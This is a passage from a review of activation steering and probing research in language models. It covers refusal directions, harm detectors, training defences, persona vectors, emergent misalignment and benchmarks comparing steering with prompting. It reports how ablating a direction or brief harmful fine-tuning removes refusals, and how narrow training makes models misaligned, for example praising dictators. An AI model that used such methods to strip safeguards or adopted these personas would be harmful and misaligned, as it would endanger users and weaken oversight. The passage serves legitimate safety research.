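The single directions transferred poorly, but one direction from mixed examples removed most refusals of every kind. Results from sparse autoencoders were consistent with this, showing a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few. Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a general safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the result in Gemma, where ablating the same direction removed only 1.8% of the refusals in the pool.

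A single well-chosen direction is therefore enough to switch off most refusals, but it does not capture everything the model represents when it refuses.

### Detecting harmful requests

If a model still represents a request as harmful when it fails to refuse, a detector can use that representation. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard checks whether the activation at the last instruction token is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. On harmful prompts that used persuasion, it classified 75% correctly with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a detector that tracks the projection onto a harm direction across all layers and classifies the shape of the curve with 288 parameters. On OLMo2-7B, its average F1 score over eight benchmarks was 89.3.

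Probes can score highly by relying on superficial cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that exceeded 98% accuracy on held-out examples from the same datasets. On harmful requests from other datasets, accuracy fell to between 0% and 43%. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original datasets.

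The team then had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B labelled only about 21% of these as harmless, but at least 96% after GPT-4o rephrased them. The probe had evidently learned how the harmful examples were phrased. Probes also flagged as harmful 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

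These probes mostly read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal rather than harmfulness, so the results do not directly refute Latent Guard. The threshold may also explain part of the collapse. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. Its probes ranked requests about as well on later versions of a model as on the base model, even though training had rotated the direction by up to 35 degrees. However, they still flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

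Companies have had to solve further problems to use probes in products. Google's researchers report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes trained on short inputs fail on long ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) smooths a linear probe's output over neighbouring tokens so that a single spike does not block an answer.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that uses a small recurrent network instead of a single direction. The network has about 350,000 parameters, reads activations at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. The team at Reflection AI trained it on more than a million labelled passages from sessions in which models acted as agents. It was compared with a language model that read the text, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions.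 The detector caught 93.1% of harmful passages and the language model caught 72.7%. Running the detector on an extra graphics processor slowed the main model's output by 0.6%. Language models supplied the labels, so the scores measure agreement with those models' interpretation of the company's policy.

### Strengthening refusal, and the problem of public weights

Developers can also use the diagnosis during training. HARC, Chua and colleagues' method, trains a model so that signals for harm and refusal rise together. For a harmful request, the loss is

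max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the activations' cosine similarities with the two directions and m is a target. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. Harmless requests incur a loss when either similarity is positive. The method applies the same rule while the model is answering, to catch harm that did not register in the prompt.

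The table compares HARC with RepBend, which reshapes representations more broadly. The second column covers harmless requests that look harmful, and the last gives the average score on five tests of general ability.

| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8 |
| with HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0 |
| with RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 55.1 |
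| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.2% | 9.1% | 71.4 |
| with HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 71.7 |
| with RepBend | 1.9% | 100% | 46.2 |

RepBend stopped more attacks largely by refusing almost everything. HARC avoided that, but it can only strengthen a harm signal that already exists. For the one type of attack that barely registered on either direction, HARC reduced the success rate only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. The team did not test attackers who knew how the defence worked.

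Later fine-tuning can weaken refusal, even unintentionally. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that the refusal direction drifts during ordinary instruction training, and that penalising the drift preserves more of the model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach. In the five models studied in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), deliberately harmful training reduced the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. A defence applied during the training kept it at 0.34–0.77.

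In the same study, harmful training rotated the harmfulness direction by an average of 54 degrees without the defence and 20 degrees with it. But Zhao and colleagues found that such training hardly changed a model's internal assessment of harm. Both findings can be true, because harmful and harmless requests may remain separable after the direction between them has rotated. A detector that uses a fixed direction could still fail, so it would need to be recalibrated after each round of training.

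These defences work best when the developer controls the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further without the safeguards or run it without a detector. Chua and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo HARC. Work aimed mainly at defeating safeguards, such as *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), confirms that safety training in open-weight models is fragile. A company that keeps its weights private can prevent others from retraining the model and can run detectors on every request, although its model may depend on an equally narrow refusal signal.

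## Tracing character changes to training data

Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and it can also change the model's character in other ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave some harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators. Its answers were harmful 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course. Researchers call such broad misbehaviour after narrow training "emergent misalignment".

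Training on flawed data could thus change a model's character without the developer noticing. In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure such changes, trace them to the data and prevent them. They find a concept direction, which they call a persona vector, for a character trait. Their main examples are evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (making up facts).

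### From a description to a vector

The pipeline needs only the name of a trait and a short description. The rest is automatic:

1. A language model turns the description into five pairs of contrasting instructions, 40 questions that might bring out the trait, and a scoring guide. In each pair, one instruction asks for the trait and the other for its opposite.
2. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction.
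3. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every answer for the trait from 0 to 100. The pipeline drops answers that did not follow their instruction.
4. The pipeline averages the activations over each answer's tokens and takes the difference in means at every layer. The team then steers with each layer's vector and keeps the one that works best.

The other 20 questions serve to test how strongly a model shows the trait.

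These vectors come from a model acting on instructions, so they might have little to do with traits that a model picks up in later training. One reason to think they are related is that the directions form early in pretraining, before the model learns to follow instructions or picks up those traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and found that they still steered the finished chat model.

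### Predicting a trait from the shift in activations

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on many small datasets. Some datasets openly displayed one of the three traits. Others contained mistakes in one subject, such as medicine, code or mathematics, and came with a correct version for comparison. Training on the flawed datasets often strengthened traits that their text did not show. For example, models trained on wrong solutions to maths problems scored higher on evil.

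For each fine-tuned model, the team measured how far training had moved the activations along the persona vector:

shift = u · (h_after − h_before)

Here u is the trait vector scaled to unit length, and h is the average activation at the last token of the prompt. Across the datasets, the correlation between the shift and the trait score ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, depending on the trait and model. The shift along one trait's vector also correlated with the scores for other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86. Bad data tends to raise several traits together, so each vector partly captures something common to all of them.

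The shift is more reliable for comparing models than as an absolute measure. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and measured its shift along a misalignment direction they had built. The model moved towards misalignment on the answers used to build the direction, but slightly away from it on ordinary answers to Chen and colleagues' test questions, even though it now gave some misaligned answers. In both cases it was further towards misalignment than a model trained on secure code.

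### Screening data before training

The same vector can score training data before anyone trains on it. For a prompt x with the training answer y, Chen and colleagues have the unmodified model write its own answer y′ and calculate the projection difference:

u · (h(x, y) − h(x, y′))

where h is now the average activation over the answer. Suppose a training answer voices a villain in a story and has a projection of 3.4. If the model's own answer has a projection of 1.4, the difference is 2.0, and training on the example would push the model towards the trait. If the model's own answer scores 3.3, the model already writes villains this way and has little to learn from the example. The average over a dataset gives a warning about the whole dataset, and the individual scores show which examples to inspect.

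Chen and colleagues also tried this on real chat logs, including the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. They removed the examples that a language model had flagged for the trait based on their text, but fine-tuning on high-scoring examples among the rest still raised the trait. The high-scoring examples included some that a text filter would probably miss. Some requests for romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy, and some answers to vague questions, in which the assistant filled in details the user never gave, scored high for hallucination.

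Kowal, Paulo and colleagues tested the method independently in *Concept Influence* (2026). They mixed flawed and sound examples in equal parts, ranked them by several scores, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones and retrained the two models that Chen and colleagues had used. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait. Training on only the top 10 to 20% could make a model more "evil" than training on everything. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full mixture and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

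Projection worked worst on the maths mistakes. A simpler version that skips the model's own answer sometimes failed completely on them. The projection difference did better, but it was less reliable than influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how each example would change the model. This weakness matters because people and text filters are also unlikely to flag wrong arithmetic as malicious. Projection is faster, however. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simpler version, 142 seconds with the projection difference and about 1,160 seconds with influence functions, excluding the lengthy preparation that influence functions need.

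In a more realistic test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Training on the full set raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples with the lowest projection on the evil vector gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. Filtering therefore prevented most of the increase in the evil score, though that increase was small to begin with.

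### Directions behind emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause without first choosing a trait. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, and every dataset made the model broadly misaligned. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare activations before and after training, took the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most, and steered the model with each one.

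Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. The increase in this feature alone separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm.

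The team proposes that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some of them bad. Strengthening a bad character makes wrong advice more probable, which lowers the training loss, but it also strengthens the character's other habits. A reinforcement learning experiment gave some support for this. The reasoning model o3-mini received only a numerical reward for wrong answers, with no misaligned text to imitate, and it still became broadly misaligned. It sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character in its written reasoning.

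The feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the usual tests detected a problem only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The misalignment was easy to repair in this case, as training on 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%.

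*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security made 17 to 35% of answers misaligned. Steering a well-behaved Gemma 3 27B with a single feature, which responds to attempts to unlock an "evil" mode, made 62% of its answers misaligned. But only a fifth of the selected features could induce misalignment, and those that had shifted most during training were no more effective than the others. A large shift is therefore a reason to test whether a feature causes misalignment, but it doesn't show that it does.

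Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A filter based only on high activation could therefore discard a lot of harmless fiction.

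The training method also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. LoRA led to 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning to 0.3%, which is close to the rate for a model trained on secure code. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, led to about 22% misaligned answers. A projection score is the same whichever method the developer later uses, so it cannot predict the outcome by itself.

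### Steering after training or during it

If a dataset is useful but also induces a bad trait, a developer can subtract the trait's persona vector whenever the fine-tuned model runs. Chen and colleagues found that this reduces the trait but can harm the model's general ability. Their alternative, preventative steering, adds the vector for the bad trait during fine-tuning and no longer adds it after training.

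A simplified example shows why this might work. Suppose that fitting the data requires a projection of 3 on the evil vector, and that the model starts at 0. If steering adds 3 during training, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the projection returns to 0 when the steering stops. If steering subtracts 3 instead, the weights have to change enough to add 6, and the projection is 6 when the steering stops.

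*Follow up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compared steering during fine-tuning with steering afterwards, while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Learning new facts can make a model more likely to make facts up, since both involve stating things it previously had no basis for. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Both kinds of steering could bring hallucination back to its original level, but steering afterwards cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores. Steering during training left accuracy at 79% and didn't change MMLU scores.

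An audit by Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found less favourable results. They fine-tuned three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait scores to between 89 and 100. The table shows the trait scores with the strongest steering, and how often the models trained on hallucination data complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench test.

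| Model | Sycophancy left | Hallucination left | Harmful requests met, no steering | Harmful requests met, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 77.3 | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 94.6 | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 70.0 | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Most of the hallucination remained after steering. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Another is that the data Tang and colleagues used showed the trait openly instead of inducing it as a side effect.

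The effect on refusal was much larger than on hallucination, and it improved safety, apparently by countering damage from the training data. With sycophancy, safety did not always change in the same direction. On Llama, successful HarmBench attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on another safety test fell. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of runs, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single run.

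Drake and Eberstadt instead steered models away from the misalignment direction while training them on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter one, while steering with random vectors caused no increase. They warn that suppressing the direction is not a general remedy. The result also follows from the simplified example, so it fits Chen and colleagues' reasoning better than it first appears to.

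Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used ablation instead. Before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice, Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from it that separate reckless from cautious speakers. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, so the experiment cannot show that ablation prevents broader misalignment without also preventing the model from learning the training task. Removing the same directions after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

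A simpler alternative is inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to show the bad trait, then leaves that instruction out after training. Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, found that steering during training suppressed sycophancy better than inoculation prompting in a small Gemma model, and that both methods eliminated emergent misalignment in two larger models. However, a reader pointed out that those two models had misalignment rates of only 1.4% and 2.6% when neither method was used, measured on eight questions. The misalignment results are therefore weak evidence about which method would work better in a serious case.

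### Unnamed traits, small models and automatic judges

A persona vector can detect only a trait that somebody thought to describe. Wang and colleagues' approach depends less on anticipating the trait, since the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the 100 features whose activation rose most on the training data alone. But the team still needed questions that revealed a misbehaviour it already knew about to confirm that those features mattered.

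Describing a trait is not always enough to get a working vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested the pipeline on 53 traits in two models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce examples of evil, so there was nothing to average, but a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the model worked. Nine traits that matter for AI agents, including autonomy and opportunism, were already so strong in both models that steering raised their scores by only 2 to 4 points on average.

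Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The main exception is GPT-4o, in which OpenAI studied autoencoder features, not vectors from Chen and colleagues' pipeline. Results can change with size even within the 7-to-32-billion range. Drake and Eberstadt found that LoRA training on insecure code caused clear misalignment at 32 billion parameters but almost none at 7 or 14 billion.

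Language models also score the traits. In the pipeline, the same judge selects the answers that define a vector and later measures the vector's effect, so anything the judge consistently misses would affect both steps. Chen and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings. Drake and Eberstadt, who used a different judge, scored 200 answers themselves and agreed with it on 176. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct values on its 100-point scale. By its scores, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the same code presented as teaching material, whereas Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment without the teaching context.

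## How reliable steering is, and how it compares with prompting

Many of the experiments described so far test a steering method on only one or two tasks, and some don't compare it with the simplest alternative, asking the model for the behaviour. Larger comparisons now cover dozens of behaviours or hundreds of concepts. They measure how often steering has the intended effect, what else it changes, and whether an instruction in the prompt would have worked better.

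### Steering towards 36 behaviours

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a difference in means, usually calculated from hundreds of paired prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested CAA on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. In the set on short-sightedness, for example, the model can choose 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Braun filled in each answer, recorded the activations there, and averaged the difference between the two answers' activations over 250 questions. Braun then added this vector at layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-chat while the model read 500 new questions.

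The outcome measure was the gap between the model's scores (logits) for the two answers:

m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

Steering raised m on average, as intended, but m fell for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others. These figures count every fall in m, however small, so the model did not necessarily change its answer.

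Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours could be steered well. One is how closely the differences for individual questions agree in direction, measured by their average cosine similarity with the steering vector. If two questions give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is their mean, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long, but their mean is only (1, 0), and the similarity is 0.32. Most of what distinguishes the two answers cancels out in this mean, so it is not close in direction to either difference.

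The other property is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this with the discriminability index

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½ (var₊ + var₋))

where the means and variances are those of the projections. If the group means are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, d′ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Both properties correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way.

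Braun concludes that CAA fails when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. The lengths of the individual activation differences varied about as much, relative to their average, for behaviours that steered well as for those that didn't, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that different questions need different steering strengths. A behaviour can also be hard to steer even when it is easy to detect. In one example where CAA worked badly, a classifier could still separate the two groups of activations cleanly.

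These results all come from single-token answers by one small model released in 2023. But earlier work that Braun reviews found that much the same behaviours were also hard to steer in Qwen-14B-Chat, and that vectors became less effective when the prompt changed.

### Seven ways to build the same vector

Braun compared seven formats for the training prompts, using different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The formats gave very different vectors for the same behaviour, with average cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but none was consistently better than the others. All seven raised m on average while moving 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way, depending on the format.

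Behaviours that steered well with one format mostly steered well with the others, so reliability seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the wording. Results for individual questions agreed much less across formats, and for some pairs of formats the correlation was negative. One vector may therefore shift the answer to a question in the wrong direction while another shifts it in the right one.

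The comparison also shows that directional agreement is a limited warning sign of unreliable steering. When the prompts contained an instruction and no filled-in answer, the individual differences agreed so closely that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector, but steering was no more reliable. Presumably the instruction adds nearly the same difference to every pair, whatever the behaviour. So agreement is useful for comparing behaviours within one format, but a developer can't make steering reliable just by choosing a format with high agreement.

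### AxBench

Braun's experiment did not include prompting as a competitor. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on four lists of 500 concepts, two for Gemma-2 2B and two for Gemma-2 9B. The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f), and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

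score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a method cannot score well by mentioning bridges throughout the answer while ignoring the request. For each concept, the team chose the steering strength on five instructions and tested it on five others.

A second test measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. The table gives averages over both models. LoReFT trains small edits to the activations. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains a single vector to both detect and produce a concept.

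| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means detected concepts best, but when used to steer, it scored about a quarter as much as a prompt. The linear probe detected concepts almost as well but barely steered at all. The detection test was easy, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

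Much of prompting's lead comes from its results on the larger model. On Gemma-2 2B it scored about 0.71, the same as LoReFT, but on the 9B model it scored 1.07 and LoReFT only 0.77. This makes sense, because larger chat models tend to follow instructions better. Another language model wrote the prompts, so they took little effort to produce. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the procedure with prompts averaging 93 tokens and got almost the same score on the 9B model, 1.079.

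### What better vectors changed

The low scores of 2025 were partly due to how people had obtained the vectors. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called RePS for training them. Each training example pairs an answer that contains the concept with an ordinary answer to the same instruction. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it to the model's activations makes the first answer more likely, and removing the activations' projection onto it makes the second more likely. The steering strength varies at random during training so that the vector works over a range of strengths.

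| Model and layer | Prompt | Difference in means | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.297 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.178 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.322 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.158 | 0.624 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 1.486 | – | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.547 | – | 1.269 |

A single trained vector closed most of the gap with prompting at the earlier layer of each Gemma-2 model and beat prompting once. The paired answers account for only part of the improvement. At layer 20 of the 9B model, a vector also trained with varying strengths, but only to make the steered answers likely, scored 0.788. On the two Gemma-3 models, prompting kept a lead of about 0.26 to 0.28. The Gemma-3 scores are not comparable with the Gemma-2 scores because the Gemma-3 tests allowed answers six times as long and used fewer concepts.

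*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained interventions to imitate what a prompt does to the activations. Its best version beat prompting and LoRA at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models, so prompting no longer has the top score on every part of the benchmark. The gain over prompting came from expressing the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the request.

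Sparse autoencoders also did better on a second attempt. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that many features had misleading names. They matched the features of Gemma-2 9B to the tags that people had given Stack Exchange posts, kept the best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. Steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA score. Prompting stayed ahead because it also improved, probably because a plain label such as "baseball" is easier to follow. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage", which makes it less useful in products than in research. They also found that the judge had given a concept score of zero to some answers that matched the label, so small differences between AxBench scores deserve little weight.

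### RealControlBench

Working a concept into a short answer is an easy task. *RealControlBench*, released in October 2026, covers five areas closer to practical use than this: following a formatting rule, deciding when to use tools, solving mathematics problems, shortening written reasoning, and judging whether an agent's next action is safe. It tests Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it without steering, with an instruction in the prompt, and with up to six steering methods.

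Three of the six methods are CAA, a linear probe's normal vector, and ITI. Two others use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. "PCA" applies it to the activations, and "LAT" applies it to the differences between paired activations. The sixth method, used only on Gemma, steers with a sparse autoencoder feature.

Each cell in this table gives the percentage of successes without steering, with a prompt, and with the best steering method for that model and task.

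| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting rules | 3.2 / 95.6 / 39.3 | 0.5 / 90.9 / 28.0 | 0.5 / 89.9 / 34.0 |
| First tool-use decision | 32.0 / 40.5 / 42.0 | 25.7 / 41.0 / 29.2 | 38.7 / 65.7 / 46.3 |
| First decision and follow-up | 13.0 / 24.5 / 18.3 | 2.0 / 20.8 / 4.0 | 20.5 / 45.3 / 26.5 |
| Tool use in a long conversation | 8.3 / 9.5 / 10.5 | 3.0 / 4.7 / 7.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
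| Safety judgements | 37.2 / 46.9 / 48.3 | 34.7 / 51.1 / 46.1 | 33.8 / 48.9 / 51.1 |

The table makes steering look better than it is, because it shows the result of whichever steering method scored highest. For the formatting rules, the team also chose each steering method's layer and strength by its results on the evaluation questions. Prompting had no such advantage and still scored more than 50 points higher.

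How well steering controls formatting depends heavily on the rule. To build the vectors, the team contrasted questions with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", then steered the model on new questions that contained no instruction. An answer counted as a success only if it obeyed the rule, made sense and addressed the question.

| Rule | Best steering: Qwen | Best steering: Llama | Best steering: Gemma | Prompt, all three models |
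|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase only | 89.5% | 82.5% | 89.0% | 88.5–97.5% |
| One sentence | 71.0% | 29.0% | 13.0% | 86.0–94.0% |
| No commas | 31.0% | 33.0% | 63.5% | 91.0–95.0% |
| End with a question | 15.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 89.0–94.0% |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.5–97.5% |

Steering nearly matched prompting on lowercase, which applies to every word. It failed completely on the fixed ending, which requires specific words at one point in the text. Steering is badly suited to that because it applies the same push to every token. Huang and Wang found the same pattern with CAVs, which changed the style of a text more easily than they inserted an emoticon.

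ITI did worst, again because reading a concept is different from steering with it. ITI chooses the attention heads whose probes are most accurate. On Qwen3-8B, probes on 650 of the 1,152 heads perfectly distinguished prompts with the fixed-ending instruction from prompts without it. ITI therefore had to pick 48 of those heads by an arbitrary tie-break, and its success rate on that instruction was zero.

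### A good first step and a poor second one

In the tool-use test, a model should call a tool if it can, ask for any missing detail, or explain that no available tool fits. Qwen3-8B made the right first decision in 42.0% of 600 cases with PCA steering and 40.5% with prompting, a difference of nine cases.

The follow-up test continued the 400 cases in which the correct first step was not to call a tool. The user then supplied the missing detail, or the missing tool became available, and the model had to make the call. It got both steps right in 65 cases (16.25%) with PCA steering and 98 (24.5%) with prompting. The steering vector stayed active throughout, so the effect that helped the model avoid a call in the first step may have made it harder to call the tool in the second. The first test also included 200 cases in which the model should call a tool immediately, so its scores and the follow-up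 scores cover partly different cases.

Over longer conversations with working tools, the best steering methods succeeded slightly more often than prompting on all three models, but success rates were so low that the difference matters little in practice. On Gemma, steering succeeded in seven out of 600 conversations and prompting in six.

### Do gains in mathematics carry over?

For mathematics, the team built vectors from 160 MATH500 problems by contrasting correct solutions from GPT-5.1 with the model's own attempts. It used 60 more problems to choose the settings, then tested the vectors on the remaining 280 with those settings fixed. It also tested the same vectors on two sets of competition problems, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The table shows the number of problems solved, converted from percentages.

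| Method | Qwen: MATH500 (of 280) | Qwen: AMC (of 40) | Qwen: AIME (of 30) | Llama: MATH500 (of 280) | Llama: AMC (of 40) | Llama: AIME (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 228 | 24 | 3 | 136 | 10 | 2 |
| Prompt | 222 | 23 | 6 | 146 | 9 | 2 |
| CAA | 235 | 24 | 3 | 129 | 12 | 3 |
| PCA | 235 | 24 | 7 | 137 | 11 | 3 |
| LAT | 232 | 24 | 8 | 139 | 14 | 1 |
| Linear probe | 236 | 24 | 5 | 145 | 11 | 1 |
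| ITI | 233 | 23 | 7 | 133 | 12 | 1 |

All five methods raised Qwen's MATH500 score, by four to eight problems, but none raised its AMC score. With LAT, Qwen solved eight AIME problems instead of three, while Llama solved one instead of two. On Gemma, no method changed the MATH500 result by more than two problems, and the model solved no AIME problems with any of them. AMC and AIME have too few problems to show whether the larger changes are real. Even so, the results show that a vector chosen for its MATH500 score can't be relied on to give a similar gain on other benchmarks. CAA, for example, lowered Llama's MATH500 score but raised its AMC and AIME scores.

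Prompting was a weak alternative to steering here. It lowered the MATH500 scores of two of the three models, which might be expected when the difficulty is in solving the problem rather than understanding what the user wants.

### Side effects

The loss of accuracy from controlling a model is clearest when the aim is to shorten its reasoning. Prompting for brevity cut the reasoning by 30 to 42%, and accuracy on the 500 MATH500 problems fell by three to five points. On Qwen and Gemma, no steering method cut the length by more than about 3%. On Llama, the linear probe cut it by 23%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%, and CAA and LAT had much the same effect. The prompt shortened Llama's reasoning more than any of these methods did, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

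The safety results show that steering can improve a model's score and still leave it useless for the task. The model saw the next command an agent wanted to run and had to label it "safe" or "unsafe". LAT beat the prompt by only four examples on Qwen and three on Gemma, and no method came near the accuracy of always answering "safe". Because most of the commands were safe, that answer would have been right 65% of the time on Qwen's examples, 75% on Llama's and 86% on Gemma's. Unsteered Qwen scored about the same as if it had called every command unsafe, so much of the gain from steering probably came from fewer false alarms.

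Steering for a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, as it did for one Llama model in the audit of preventative persona steering. A vector for style or agreeableness may overlap with the directions a model uses to recognise or refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore need to repeat their safety tests after any steering.

### The dose problem

Steering strongly enough to produce a clear effect may also damage the answer. Wu, Arora and colleagues plotted scores for expressing the concept and following the instruction at 14 strengths. The instruction score fell as strength increased with every method. The concept score mostly kept rising in later layers, but in earlier layers it rose to a peak and then fell, so beyond that point both scores were falling.

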